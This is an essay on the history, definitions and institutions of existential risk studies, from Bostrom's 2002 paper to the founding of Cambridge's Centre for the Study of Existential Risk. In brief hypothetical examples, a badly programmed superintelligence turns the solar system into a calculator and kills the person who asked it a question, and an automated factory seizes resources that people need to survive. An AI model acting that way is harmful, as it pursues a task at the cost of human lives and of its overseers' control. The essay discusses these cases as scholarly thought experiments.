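# Existential risk studies: its scholars, its institutions and its internal critics

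## What existential risk studies is about, and how its history is told

Existential risk studies is a small academic field that examines how humanity could go extinct or suffer a catastrophe it would never recover from, and how to prevent either outcome. Its researchers work on dangers including nuclear war, engineered pandemics, climate change, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence. The field took shape in the early 2000s around the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who set up the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford in 2005. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk followed at Cambridge in 2012.

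*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) divides the field's work into four tasks: identifying the risks, mapping their possible causes, working out what a catastrophe would mean ethically, and finding ways to prevent or soften it. Carla Zoe Cremer was then at the Oxford institute and Luke Kemp at the Cambridge centre. The ethical task takes up more of the field than an outsider might expect. Two researchers can agree on how likely a pandemic is and still disagree on whether it would be so terrible because of the deaths or because of the lost future, and that disagreement affects how "existential risk" is defined.

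### The ideas behind the definitions

In decision theory, the expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 people has an expected value of 100 lives, so someone who goes by expected value alone prefers it to saving 90 people for certain. The results look odd when the stakes are huge. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of saving a trillion lives has the same expected value as saving a million lives for certain.

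Total utilitarianism is the view that the right act maximises the sum of well-being, counting people who would not otherwise exist. On this view, extinction is bad because it prevents all the happy lives that might have followed, as well as ending existing ones. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field up to 2020, trace this conclusion to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who thought extinction was the greatest crime a utilitarian could conceive of. Not all utilitarians agree. Jan Narveson held that they should want to make people happy but be "neutral about making happy people".

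Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits, for instance to live far longer or think far better. Transhumanists therefore see more at stake in the human future than survival in our present form. Longtermism is the view that effects on the long-run future matter greatly, and strong longtermism is the view that they matter most. The usual argument is that if most people who will ever live are still to come, anyone who wants to help as many people as possible should attend to the future. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Its members started with global poverty, and many later turned to extinction risk through longtermism.

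People hold these views in different combinations. An effective altruist can give everything to malaria charities, and a longtermist can be indifferent to posthuman life. The views a researcher holds affect what they count as an existential risk.

### Four definitions and three cases

Most later writers start from the definition in Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). A risk is existential if a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and by whether the victims can recover, and called only those that are both global and "terminal" existential. By potential he meant, in large part, the chance to develop into posthumanity.

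*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) kept the structure of the earlier definition but changed its standard. It defines an existential risk as one that threatens premature extinction, or the lasting and drastic destruction of the "potential for desirable future development". The new standard is technological maturity, a state in which humanity has come close to the highest feasible levels of economic productivity and control over nature. Bostrom expected a mature civilisation to be able to settle space, redesign human biology and build artificial minds.

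In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), two other researchers linked to the Oxford institute, distinguished an existential catastrophe, the terrible event itself, from an existential risk, the chance that it happens. They defined the catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. According to Beard and Torres, they chose this definition because of the case of a worldwide totalitarian state that oppresses people for a time and then collapses. Bostrom had classed a ten-year Nazi-style regime as horrible but endurable, since humanity could recover afterwards. On the expected-value definition, such a regime can count as an existential catastrophe, because when it takes power nobody knows that it will fall. The definition also has a positive counterpart, "existential hope", the chance of something extremely good.

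In his book *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord returned to the word "potential", defining an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential through extinction, unrecoverable collapse or permanent dystopia. He left open what that potential consists of. He proposed that humanity first make itself safe and then settle the question in a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion.

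Global catastrophic risk is the broader and looser term. Under a common definition, a global catastrophe must kill about a tenth of humanity (roughly 800 million people today) or do comparable damage. Other writers include any serious harm to human well-being on a global scale.

The table applies the definitions to three outcomes. The first four rows show whether each outcome counts as an existential catastrophe, and the last row shows whether it counts as a global catastrophe.

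| Definition | Extinction | A plague kills a fifth of humanity, which then recovers | A peaceful society lasts a billion years without major new technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2002): life or its potential lost for good | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bostrom (2013): extinction or failure before technological maturity, or ruin after it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord: large loss of expected value | Yes, if the future promised to be good | Only if recovery looked doubtful at the time | Depends on the value of future lives |
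| Ord (2020): long-term potential destroyed | Yes | No, though it may raise later risks | Depends on what the potential is |
| Global catastrophic risk: a tenth of humanity dead | Yes | Yes | No |

The definitions agree that extinction is an existential catastrophe, but they differ on whether there are exceptions. In 2002 Bostrom held that humanity's voluntary end would not be an existential disaster if it really were better not to exist. By 2013 he had dropped this exception and counted every premature extinction, including any that some theory of value might find fairly benign. The expected-value definition makes the answer conditional again, because someone who expects the future to hold more suffering than happiness would not count extinction as a loss. Bostrom's "humanity" is also broader than the species, so *Homo sapiens* could disappear by changing into something else without humanity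 going extinct in his sense.

The plague would kill about 1.6 billion people at today's population, twice the usual threshold for a global catastrophe. Bostrom would class it as endurable. He said that endurable does not mean acceptable, but he also described the worst plagues and wars of the past, from the standpoint of humankind as a whole, as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Under the expected-value definition, the plague could count as an existential catastrophe even though humanity recovers. Suppose that in the worst year, with governments failing, the chance of ever rebuilding fell to one in two. Half of the future's expected value would be lost at that moment, even if humanity was then lucky enough to survive. Ord would more likely call the plague a "risk factor", something that does not itself destroy humanity's potential but makes its destruction by other means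 more likely.

The definitions differ completely on the peaceful society that stays at one level of technology. Bostrom counts it as an existential catastrophe, which he called a "crunch" in 2002 and "permanent stagnation" in 2013. Cremer and Kemp expect many people to find this counterintuitive. Bostrom did think the case unlikely, because over long periods such a society will probably either advance or collapse.

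Under the expected-value definition, the answer depends on one's ethics, and Bostrom's own figures show how much the answers can differ. A billion people living on Earth for a billion years make about 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. If future minds run on computers across the reachable universe, he puts the lower bound at 10⁵² lives. A total utilitarian who gives the larger figure a one per cent chance of being right expects 10⁵⁰ lives, and the peaceful society realises one part in 10³⁴ of that. Someone who agrees with Narveson that additional happy people add nothing may see no loss at all. The definition also requires an event that causes the loss. A world government's ban on research would be one. If advanced technology proves too difficult, which Bostrom listed in 2002 as a possible crunch, it is hard to say what the event was.

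Nobody can apply Ord's definition here without first saying what the potential is. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2024), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, suggests that on the best understanding of "potential", losing it is equivalent to losing expected value, though she admits she has no conclusive argument for this. If she is right, the ethical dispute over the expected-value definition also applies to Ord's.

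The third case, the peaceful society that never reaches technological maturity, can be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. But it kills nobody, so it is a global catastrophe only if never reaching maturity is itself "comparable damage" to hundreds of millions of deaths. If it isn't, the case is an exception to Cremer and Kemp's description of existential risks as a subset of global catastrophic risks, which does fit nuclear war and pandemics.

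### Before the field

Scientists warned of human extinction long before it became a separate field of study. Researchers from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in Chicago in 1945, a few months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Two years later the artist Martyl Langsdorf drew its Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for global destruction. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other prominent figures declared that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race". Their manifesto led to the Pugwash Conferences, which Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat began in 1957 and which scientists from both sides of the Cold War attended. Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, credit the conferences with laying vital groundwork for the Partial Test Ban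 Treaty of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972.

The main worry about nuclear war shifted from radioactive fallout in 1955 to smoke in the early 1980s. Luis and Walter Alvarez had proposed in 1980 that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs by throwing up dust that shut out the sun. The astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues modelled a similar effect for nuclear war, in which soot from firestorms rises into the stratosphere and blocks sunlight, causing harvests to fail around the world. The atmospheric scientist Richard Turco named this "nuclear winter". Sagan took the finding to the public in the magazine *Parade*, where he wrote that extinction was a real possibility. He also calculated that extinction could prevent the births of some 500 trillion people, assuming humanity would otherwise last another ten million years on Earth. Bostrom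 later built on this kind of calculation.

Beard and Torres also credit the philosopher John Leslie and the cosmologist Martin Rees with helping to found the field. Leslie's *The End of the World* traces many routes to disaster and gives the most detailed defence of the "doomsday argument". Leslie asks readers to think of themselves as a random draw from all humans who will ever live. If about 100 billion have been born so far and the final total is 200 billion, the chance of being among the first 100 billion is one in two; if the total is 100 trillion, it is one in a thousand. Being born this early is therefore 500 times more likely if the total is 200 billion, which, on this argument, should raise readers' estimates of the chance that the end is near. Bostrom thought in 2002 that the reasoning might be sound in theory but that applying it to our actual situation would be a mistake. In *Our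 Final Century* (2003), Rees surveyed dangers from biotechnology to particle physics and gave civilisation perhaps a 50 per cent chance of surviving the next hundred years. Beard and Torres see little scientific value in the number, though they grant that it drew attention.

Apart from Leslie and Rees, most of these people concentrated on one danger and worried most about the people it would kill. Beard and Torres date the field proper from Bostrom's 2002 paper because he grouped the dangers under one concept and defined it by the loss of potential.

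### Three waves, by two participants

Beard and Torres divide the field's work into three "waves", by which they mean paradigms in the sense used by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, sets of concepts and practices that researchers share. They distinguish the waves by their definitions of key terms, motivating values, classification schemes and methods. The first wave came out of transhumanism and total utilitarianism. The second began with effective altruism after 2009. The third developed more recently, as people from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy entered the field.

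Bostrom's definition belongs to the first wave and the expected-value definition to the second. In the third, many researchers name the outcome they mean, such as extinction or the collapse of civilisation, or use the term "global catastrophic risk". The definitions reflect different values. First-wave authors wanted to keep a vast posthuman future possible, while the effective altruists of the second wave wanted the most value possible, with no prior commitment to a posthuman future. Third-wave researchers hold a mixture of ethical views, and some care chiefly about the people who would live through the catastrophe.

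The way scholars classify risks changed too. First-wave scholars sorted them by outcome and by cause, such as natural events, accidents and hostile acts. Effective altruists also ranked problems by how neglected, tractable and important they are. A danger can rank high on these criteria without being the most likely, which is part of how Beard and Torres explain the movement's preference for AI safety. Third-wave schemes cover the threatened society as well as the hazard. They distinguish the hazard from the vulnerability that lets it do harm and from the exposure that brings the two together.

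As for method, early authors followed causal chains from trigger to disaster and drew on abstract arguments like Leslie's. Second-wave researchers rely on subjective probabilities, which they take from expert surveys, simple models or their own best judgement. Third-wave researchers prefer systems thinking, which deals with feedback loops and sudden shifts.

Beard and Torres caution that the waves are not cohesive groups or schools, that many scholars have moved between them without noticing any great change of mind, and that no wave has replaced the one before. The scheme therefore works better for sorting ideas than for dividing the field's history into periods. In their own account, Rees is both one of the concerned scientists who preceded the field and a co-author of a third-wave paper from 2018. Bostrom founded the first wave and appears again in the third with a typology of civilisation's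 vulnerabilities, which Beard and Torres find still centred on hazards. They also estimate that many of the field's scholars, perhaps a large majority, were longtermist effective altruists at the time of writing, when the third wave had already begun.

SJ Beard and Émile P. Torres both took part in the history they tell. Beard co-edited the anthology in which the chapter appears. Torres entered the argument over definitions early with *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres, 2015), an article on the difficulties in Bostrom's wording. The chapter presents Torres's later work on who might deliberately cause a catastrophe as part of the third wave. It treats the three waves a little unevenly, ending its accounts of the first two with their limits and its account of the third with lessons that the rest of the field should learn from it.

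Beard and Torres's starting date has some outside support. Cremer and Kemp adopt it, though this is weak confirmation because they cite Beard and Torres for it. But they also counted 1,046 citations of Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers by May 2021, which is a lot for such a small field. Still, where a history begins depends on the historian's purpose. In the chapter with Rachel Bronson, Beard places the "true foundation" of the study of existential risk with the scientists and philosophers of the Second World War and the years just after. The chapter also discusses Martin Luther King's opposition to nuclear weapons and indigenous peoples' resistance to testing and mining on their land. It is a history of people who tried to reduce the danger, and Bostrom's concept matters less to it. The two chapters also differ on where the Doomsday Clock moved after the first Soviet test in 1949. Beard and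 Bronson give three minutes to midnight, while Beard and Torres give five.

The historian Thomas Moynihan starts much further back, tracing the idea of human extinction from antiquity in his book *X-Risk*. Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, an interview with a summary of the book, sets out the main steps. Moynihan argues that for most of Western history, educated people could not take extinction seriously because they believed that value was indestructible. Aristotle supposed that every art and science had been lost and found again countless times. Kant was ready to bet all he owned that some other planet in the solar system had inhabitants. Moynihan does not count religious prophecies of the end as forerunners of the idea, because an apocalypse is a judgement and has a meaning, whereas extinction would just happen and the universe would carry on without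 us.

In Moynihan's account, people began to think seriously about human extinction in the eighteenth century. Geologists found how old the Earth was, naturalists came to accept that fossils were the remains of vanished species, and Thomas Bayes showed how to reason numerically about events without precedent. Beard and Torres tell part of the same story, including Georges Cuvier's work on mammoths and Charles Darwin's theory of evolution, but they put more weight on the second half of the twentieth century. Extinction became a practical worry then, because scientists first agreed on something, other than the eventual running-down of the universe, that could kill everyone.

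Moynihan was working with the Future of Humanity Institute at the time of the interview, so he, like Beard and Torres, is involved in the field whose history he tells. He told his interviewers that historians often use the past to discredit present standards, and that he wanted to show where people had made clear progress. He presents concern for humanity's potential as a discovery, like the discovery that species die out. Beard and Torres treat it as a premise of the field's early work, one that later researchers can do without.

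## 2002 to 2011: Bostrom's concept and the Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom's 2002 paper began as a talk on threats to human survival, which he gave in April 2001 at a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto. The institute promotes nanotechnology, the prospect of building machines atom by atom. In a notice on its website, *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, Bostrom called the paper a "beefed-up version" of the talk and asked for comments. The *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published the paper in March 2002, when he was in the philosophy department at Yale.

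Most earlier writers had warned about one danger at a time. Bostrom put nuclear war, asteroids, engineered viruses and hostile machines into one category because he thought they shared features that made ordinary risk management inadequate. People learned to live with epidemics and car accidents by trial and error, but nobody can learn from an extinction. Protection against extinction also benefits every country, so each has a reason to let the others pay for it. Researchers had neglected the subject too, and he complained that there was more scholarly work on the life of the dung fly.

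He also held that a risk can be existential even if the disaster later turns out to have been impossible. Before the first atomic test, some of the bomb's builders worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that it could not have done so, but they weren't sure, and Bostrom counted this as an existential risk because people have to act on the probabilities they have. This widens the field to include dangers from technologies that nobody has built, even though they have no track record.

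The concept's other novelty was to measure a catastrophe by the potential lost. In his 2013 paper Bostrom explains this with a thought experiment by the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. If only deaths matter, they are right, because the first difference is 99 times the second. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater. Civilisation is a few thousand years old and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion, so the last one per cent of deaths would prevent almost all of human history from taking place.

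### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom sorted existential disasters into four outcomes. One of them, the "bang", is sudden extinction through an accident or a deliberate act. He ranked the bangs roughly from most to least probable, as a starting point for discussion. Malicious use of nanotechnology came first, and his example was a terrorist who releases self-replicating robots the size of bacteria, which then eat the biosphere. Nuclear war came second, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living came third. Fourth was a badly programmed superintelligence, a machine far beyond human intellect. Asked to solve a mathematical problem, it might turn all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device and kill the person who asked. Asteroids came tenth and runaway global warming last. He left out supervolcanoes and the loss of biodiversity because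 he thought them too unlikely to destroy humanity.

In a "crunch", people survive but never become posthuman. This could happen if a war destroyed modern technology and the survivors could not rebuild it because their ancestors had already burned the coal and oil that were easy to reach. Bostrom thought crunches much less likely than bangs.

A "shriek" is a posthuman future that realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. Bostrom's example is a computer copy of a person's mind. The copy makes itself cleverer, uses that intelligence to improve itself further, and ends up ruling a world arranged to suit its tastes.

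In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation slowly loses the things we value. Bostrom imagined minds that can copy themselves almost instantly and compete for resources. Minds that spend part of their time on "hobbies" fall behind those that only work, and may eventually die out. The survivors might not be conscious. He thought the only protection might be a "singleton", a single decision-maker at the highest level, such as a democratic world government. It could tax the minds that only work and help those with hobbies survive.

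Deciding which futures count as shrieks requires first deciding what is desirable, and Bostrom gave an example of how difficult that is. Many people alive today would like to live long enough to become posthuman. If a desirable future must include most of them, then even a perfectly smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years from now would be an existential disaster, because nearly all of them would be dead. He called this a profound problem about value and left it unresolved.

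Bostrom's 2013 paper replaced the four outcomes with human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. Extinction and stagnation correspond closely to bangs and crunches. He split up the whimpers, placing a wasteful race to colonise space under flawed realisation, because the civilisation was set up badly from the start, and an attack by hostile aliens on a well-run civilisation under subsequent ruination. He also added an example of flawed realisation that later writers on AI took up: a rich and capable civilisation of machines with no conscious being in it to enjoy the wealth. He accepted that his last two classes depend on value judgements.

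### Maxipok

In 2002 Bostrom wrote that putting the probability of existential catastrophe below 25 per cent would be "misguided", though he called this his subjective opinion. In 2013 he reported that people who had examined the question typically put the risk for this century at 10 to 20 per cent. One of his sources was an informal 2008 poll, whose median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 19 per cent. He warned that the respondents might not represent experts at large. The 2002 figure had no end date, so the two papers don't show that he had become more hopeful.

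Bostrom drew a rule of thumb from the size of the stakes and named it Maxipok: "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome", where an okay outcome is any that avoids existential disaster. He contrasted this with maximin, the rule of choosing the act whose worst possible result is least bad. Some cosmic accident might destroy us tomorrow whatever we do, so under maximin we should choose whatever is best on the assumption that the end is near, which he wrote would mean that we should all start partying.

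However, "okay" covers a wide range of outcomes, including both lasting peace and a ten-year Nazi-style regime from which humanity recovers. Maxipok gives no reason to prefer the peace unless the regime makes a later existential disaster more likely. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, similarly objects that Bostrom's typology sets the bar for an existential risk needlessly high and consigns history's mass violence to a lesser class. Bostrom acknowledged other moral aims besides Maxipok, but he also said that reducing existential risk should be a "dominant consideration" for anyone acting out of concern for humanity as a whole, which gives the other aims little weight when they compete for the same money.

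In the 2002 paper, Bostrom also doubted that bans on lucrative technologies would hold, so he recommended "differential technological development": slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that vaccines, for instance, come before biological weapons. He wanted superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, because it could help build defences against nanotechnology and the reverse was not true.

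He went further in the case of a country that refused to regulate machines capable of making destructive nanobots. If persuasion failed, he argued, other states would have to threaten or use force, even if the country had attacked no one. In 2013 he was more guarded, warning that governments could use speculative dangers to justify aggression, oppressive security services and the loss of civil liberties, and that this might increase existential risk overall.

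### The arithmetic of the future

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom quantified the potential lost by delaying the settlement of space. He estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, either as biological humans or as minds running on computers.

Beard and Torres write that Bostrom's calculation for biological humans starts with 10¹³ stars, each able to support about 10¹⁰ people. The inputs for computer minds are in the notes to the 2013 paper. One futurist estimates that a star could power 10⁴² computer operations a second, and a human brain needs about 10¹⁷, so each star could support 10²⁵ minds. The table assumes that each life lasts a century.

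| Step | Biological humans | Simulated minds |
|---|---|---|
| Stars in the supercluster | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| Lives per star at one time | 10¹⁰ | 10²⁵ |
| Lives in the supercluster per century | 10²³ | 10³⁸ |
| Lives lost per second of delay | about 3 × 10¹³ | about 3 × 10²⁸ |

The results agree with *Astronomical Waste*, where Bostrom gives a figure of over 10¹³ biological lives lost per second and rounds the computer figure to about 10²⁹. The smaller number is more than a thousand times the Earth's present population.

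Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should put safety before speed. Suppose, as a simplification, that a settled future would last a billion years, with the same value each year. A one-year delay then loses a billionth of the total value. Raising the chance of reaching that future by one percentage point adds a hundredth of the total, as much as ten million years of delay would lose.

The 2013 paper extends the calculation to the whole reachable universe. A draft, *Existential Risk Prevention as the Most Important Task for Humanity*, was circulating by December 2011, so the argument belongs to this period. Bostrom first takes his most cautious total, the 10¹⁶ lives possible on Earth alone. Cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, then saves 10⁸ expected lives, which he describes as a hundred times a million lives.

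He then gives the total for computer minds, 10⁵² lives, a one per cent chance of being right, which leaves 10⁵⁰ expected lives. He supposes that someone cuts existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point", which is 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻², or 10⁻²⁰. The product is 10³⁰ lives. But Bostrom states the result as a hundred billion times a billion lives, which is only 10²⁰, too small by a factor of ten billion. Readers of an effective altruist forum found the same gap in a thread called *help me understand this expected value calculation*.

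Correcting the slip makes Bostrom's claim more extreme, but an error of ten billion doesn't change the conclusion. If the future holds 10⁵² lives, almost any action with some imaginable effect on extinction seems to outweigh saving a billion people. Beard and Torres point out that a sceptic can take this absurd result as a reason to reject the reasoning. They also describe "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger threatens to create immense suffering unless you do as he asks. You are almost certain that he is lying, but if the threatened suffering is great enough, complying has the higher expected value.

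In a note to the 2013 paper, Bostrom acknowledges that very small chances and infinite values raise unresolved problems for this kind of ethics. He doesn't discuss them there, though the claim about a billionth of a billionth depends on a very small chance. The philosopher David Thorstad later challenged the estimate of the future's value.

### Does the argument need total utilitarianism?

The calculation assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it takes place or whether the person exists yet. Total utilitarians accept all of this, but many other people don't, and they may wonder why they should care about existential risk in particular.

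Bostrom replied that they have reasons of their own. He quoted the philosopher Robert Adams, who saw the future of humanity as a vast shared project, including the search for a more just society, the growth of knowledge and art, and the lives of our grandchildren. Adams thought we owe this project some loyalty, and extinction would end it. Bostrom added that extinction would frustrate many strong preferences, and that we may have a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us. A believer might expect God to be displeased if we destroyed His masterpiece. Most people also think a large genocide is no less wrong than a small one, so they should think it wrong to kill everyone. Someone committed to democracy has a reason too, if most people would support prevention after thinking it over. Bostrom found it plausible that they would, but offered no evidence.

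These replies show that one can oppose extinction without being a utilitarian, but not how much priority preventing it should have. The sum implies that we should prefer a 10⁻²⁰ reduction in risk to saving a billion living people, and nothing in Adams's loyalty to the human project implies that. Bostrom conceded that the priority may vary substantially between moral theories, and cited James Lenman's view that it hardly matters when humanity ends, as long as it isn't too soon.

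The replies are also more convincing for extinction than for the rest of his definition. In a peaceful society that never reaches technological maturity, people would still have grandchildren, make art and argue about justice. Most of Adams's project would continue, though Bostrom could say its scope had shrunk.

His argument from moral uncertainty covers that case better. He wrote that we may be wrong about what is valuable, so we should preserve humanity's ability to find out and to act on what it learns. A society stuck at one level of technology might work out what is best but be unable to bring it about. This argument doesn't depend on adding up future lives, though it does require some confidence that our descendants will be wiser than we are and that greater power won't corrupt them first.

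### An institute in Oxford

James Martin, an information technology entrepreneur who had turned to writing about the future, funded full-time work on such questions. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a magazine history based partly on interviews with former staff, reports that Bostrom heard of Martin's plans through the philosopher Julian Savulescu and made his case to Oxford's development office. According to institute lore, Bostrom also sat next to Martin at a dinner. In 2005 Martin gave the university more than £70 million, then its largest donation ever, and a small part of it paid for the Future of Humanity Institute.

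The institute began with a three-year term and lasted until Oxford closed it in 2024. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024), one of its longest-serving researchers, puts Martin's support at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012. He warns that his history is neither complete nor unbiased, and Ough discloses that his own magazine receives money from the foundation that became the institute's biggest donor. The two accounts mostly agree on the early years.

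In those years the institute had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Anders Sandberg arrived in January 2006. He knew Bostrom from the Extropians, an online transhumanist community, and both men lodged in Derek Parfit's house. Sandberg worked on the ethics of enhancing human abilities and on whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain's workings into a computer. After a workshop in 2007, he and Bostrom wrote a "roadmap" of what emulation would require. The project was technical, but the simulated lives that make up most of Bostrom's totals would be impossible without something like emulation.

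The economist Robin Hanson was a research associate. His group blog *Overcoming Bias*, started in November 2006, was a forum for work on rationality and the future. Milan Ćirković, a Serbian astrophysicist, worked with Bostrom on catastrophic risk, and another associate, Peter Taylor, started a network to bring scientific advice on risk to the insurance industry. Toby Ord, who had moved from computer science to philosophy, worked on how to estimate very small risks. Eric Drexler, the engineer best known for his ideas about nanotechnology, seems to have come later, although nanotechnology was first on Bostrom's 2002 list of bangs. Ough first names Drexler among the senior staff when describing the 2010s.

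Existential risk was not the institute's main focus at first. Its first major project, funded by the European Union, was a study of human enhancement that ran from 2006 to 2008. Existential and global catastrophic risk became one of three central interests, along with technologies that might change the human condition and how to think well about such uncertain matters. Sandberg recalls that the staff had to take on less relevant research to pay the bills and write papers that other academics would recognise. They produced 40 journal papers and five books between November 2005 and July 2007.

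### One cause at a time

In 2008 Bostrom and Ćirković published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of essays, and the institute held a conference on the subject. Sandberg regards the conference as a milestone in building an academic community. The book has three main parts, on risks from nature, unintended consequences and hostile acts. Beard and Torres call the method behind this arrangement the "etiological approach", in which researchers name a trigger, trace the steps from it to the catastrophe, and look for a step to block.

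Asteroids suit this method well. In 2002 Bostrom cited an estimate that a body at least a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once in half a million years, or a chance of about one in 5,000 per century. A body would probably have to be larger to kill everyone, perhaps three to ten kilometres wide. Astronomers can look for such bodies, and with enough warning a rocket carrying a nuclear bomb might push one off course.

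Other dangers fit the method less well. Beard and Torres object that it works only if a few causal paths lead to the disaster and researchers can model them simply enough to find a remedy. Bostrom's own examples support their objection. His crunch through exhausted resources needs two causes, because a shortage of coal and oil stops progress only after something else has destroyed our technology. He also noticed that accidents and deliberate acts can overlap, as when states keep nuclear weapons on high alert and so risk a war that nobody intended. That case fits two parts of the 2008 book. Still, the method gave a new field a clear list of things to study, and others could add the connections later.

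The doomsday argument shows the more abstract side of the period's methods. Suppose that the total number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion or 100 trillion, and that you initially give the smaller total a one per cent chance. Being born as early as you were is 500 times more probable on the smaller total, so you should raise its chance to about 83 per cent, even though you have learned nothing about specific threats such as bombs or viruses. The argument treats you as a random draw from all humans, and critics ask why the group should be all humans rather than all beings who can understand the argument. Bostrom rejected the application to our own case, but he kept the broader idea that what we observe depends on our being here to observe it. In 2010 he, Ćirković and Sandberg described an "anthropic shadow" over the record of past catastrophes. People cannot exist to study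 a catastrophe that would have wiped out their ancestors, so such events may look rarer in the record than they are.

Ord, Sandberg and Rafaela Hillerbrand raised a more practical worry, also in 2010. When scientists calculate that a disaster is extremely improbable, the chance that they have made a mistake may be larger than the probability they report. Suppose a physicist puts the risk from an experiment at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the analysis is wrong, and one in a thousand that a wrong analysis hides a disaster, the overall risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the physicist's figure. They applied this argument to fears that particle accelerators might destroy the planet, and found the earlier safety analyses somewhat flawed. The argument applies to anyone's estimates, including those of existential risk scholars.

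### The Singularity Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist outside Oxford, was working on one of these dangers at the Singularity Institute, which he had founded and which was later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. "Singularity" was the transhumanists' word for a time when machine intelligence advances so fast that it changes human life irreversibly. Yudkowsky at first belonged to a group who thought this would be good and wanted to help bring it about, but his later work was about how it could go wrong.

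Beard and Torres date the Singularity Institute to 2005, the same year as the Oxford institute, but other accounts say 2000. If the earlier date is right, an organisation for AI existed before Bostrom published his definition. Beard and Torres also say that Bostrom's 2002 warning about superintelligence echoed Yudkowsky's ideas, so the ideas, at least, were older than 2005.

The two groups had close ties. Yudkowsky spoke at the 2008 conference. Beard and Torres name him and Hanson as founders of the blog *Overcoming Bias*, which Sandberg lists as part of the Oxford institute's outreach. The blog later gave rise to LessWrong, an online forum about rationality.

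AI became central in Oxford more gradually. Bostrom started a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into a book of its own, *Superintelligence* (2014). In January 2011 the institute held its first conference explicitly on AI and circulated an early manuscript to participants. It hired Stuart Armstrong to work on technical AI safety the same year, and Daniel Dewey in 2012.

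## 2012 to 2020: the Cambridge centre, effective altruism and the money

In the summer of 2011 the philosopher Huw Price shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped create Skype. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, Price (2013) recalls that Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving artificial intelligence as from heart disease or cancer. Price was about to take up a chair at Cambridge, where he already knew Martin Rees, who worried more about biotechnology. Price brought Rees and Tallinn together, and in 2012 the three founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER).

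Price was less pessimistic than Tallinn, but he saw no good grounds for confidence either. He argued that human intelligence evolved under tight limits, because a brain has to fit through the birth canal and run on the energy in food. Our dominance over other species depends on that intelligence, and machines will not share those limits. Price also argued that machines could be dangerous even if, as some people claim, they never write philosophy or appreciate the sublime. An automated furniture factory, for example, would be dangerous if it increased its output by taking over resources that people need to survive.

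### From a website to a research centre

The founders launched a website in June 2012 and announced the centre that November, before they had premises or long-term funding. Price then asked Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to apply for grants with him. The institute's academic manager, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, took on setting up the centre while still employed in Oxford. In *Update on the establishment of Cambridge’s Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2013) writes that Tallinn gave the seed money and that the institute regarded the new centre as one of its highest priorities.

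The two groups asked the European Research Council to fund "A New Science of Existential Risk", a five-year project to be led by Price, Rees, Bostrom and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta. The bid passed two rounds and failed in the last. Ó hÉigeartaigh told readers of his update that it had always been a long shot to ask for so much money for something that was not a traditional discipline. A British research council also turned the centre down. He had hoped for money from such bodies partly because a centre that depends on its founders' donations looks less reputable. After the refusals, he turned to foundations.

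The founders also worried about reputation, and Price told the science writer Sophie Hebden that they had filled the advisory board with eminent people to "counter any perception of flakiness". Its members included the physicist Stephen Hawking and the geneticist George Church. When Hebden (2015) described the centre in *Playing with Technological Dominoes* that April, it was still a network of people, with three researchers due to start by the summer.

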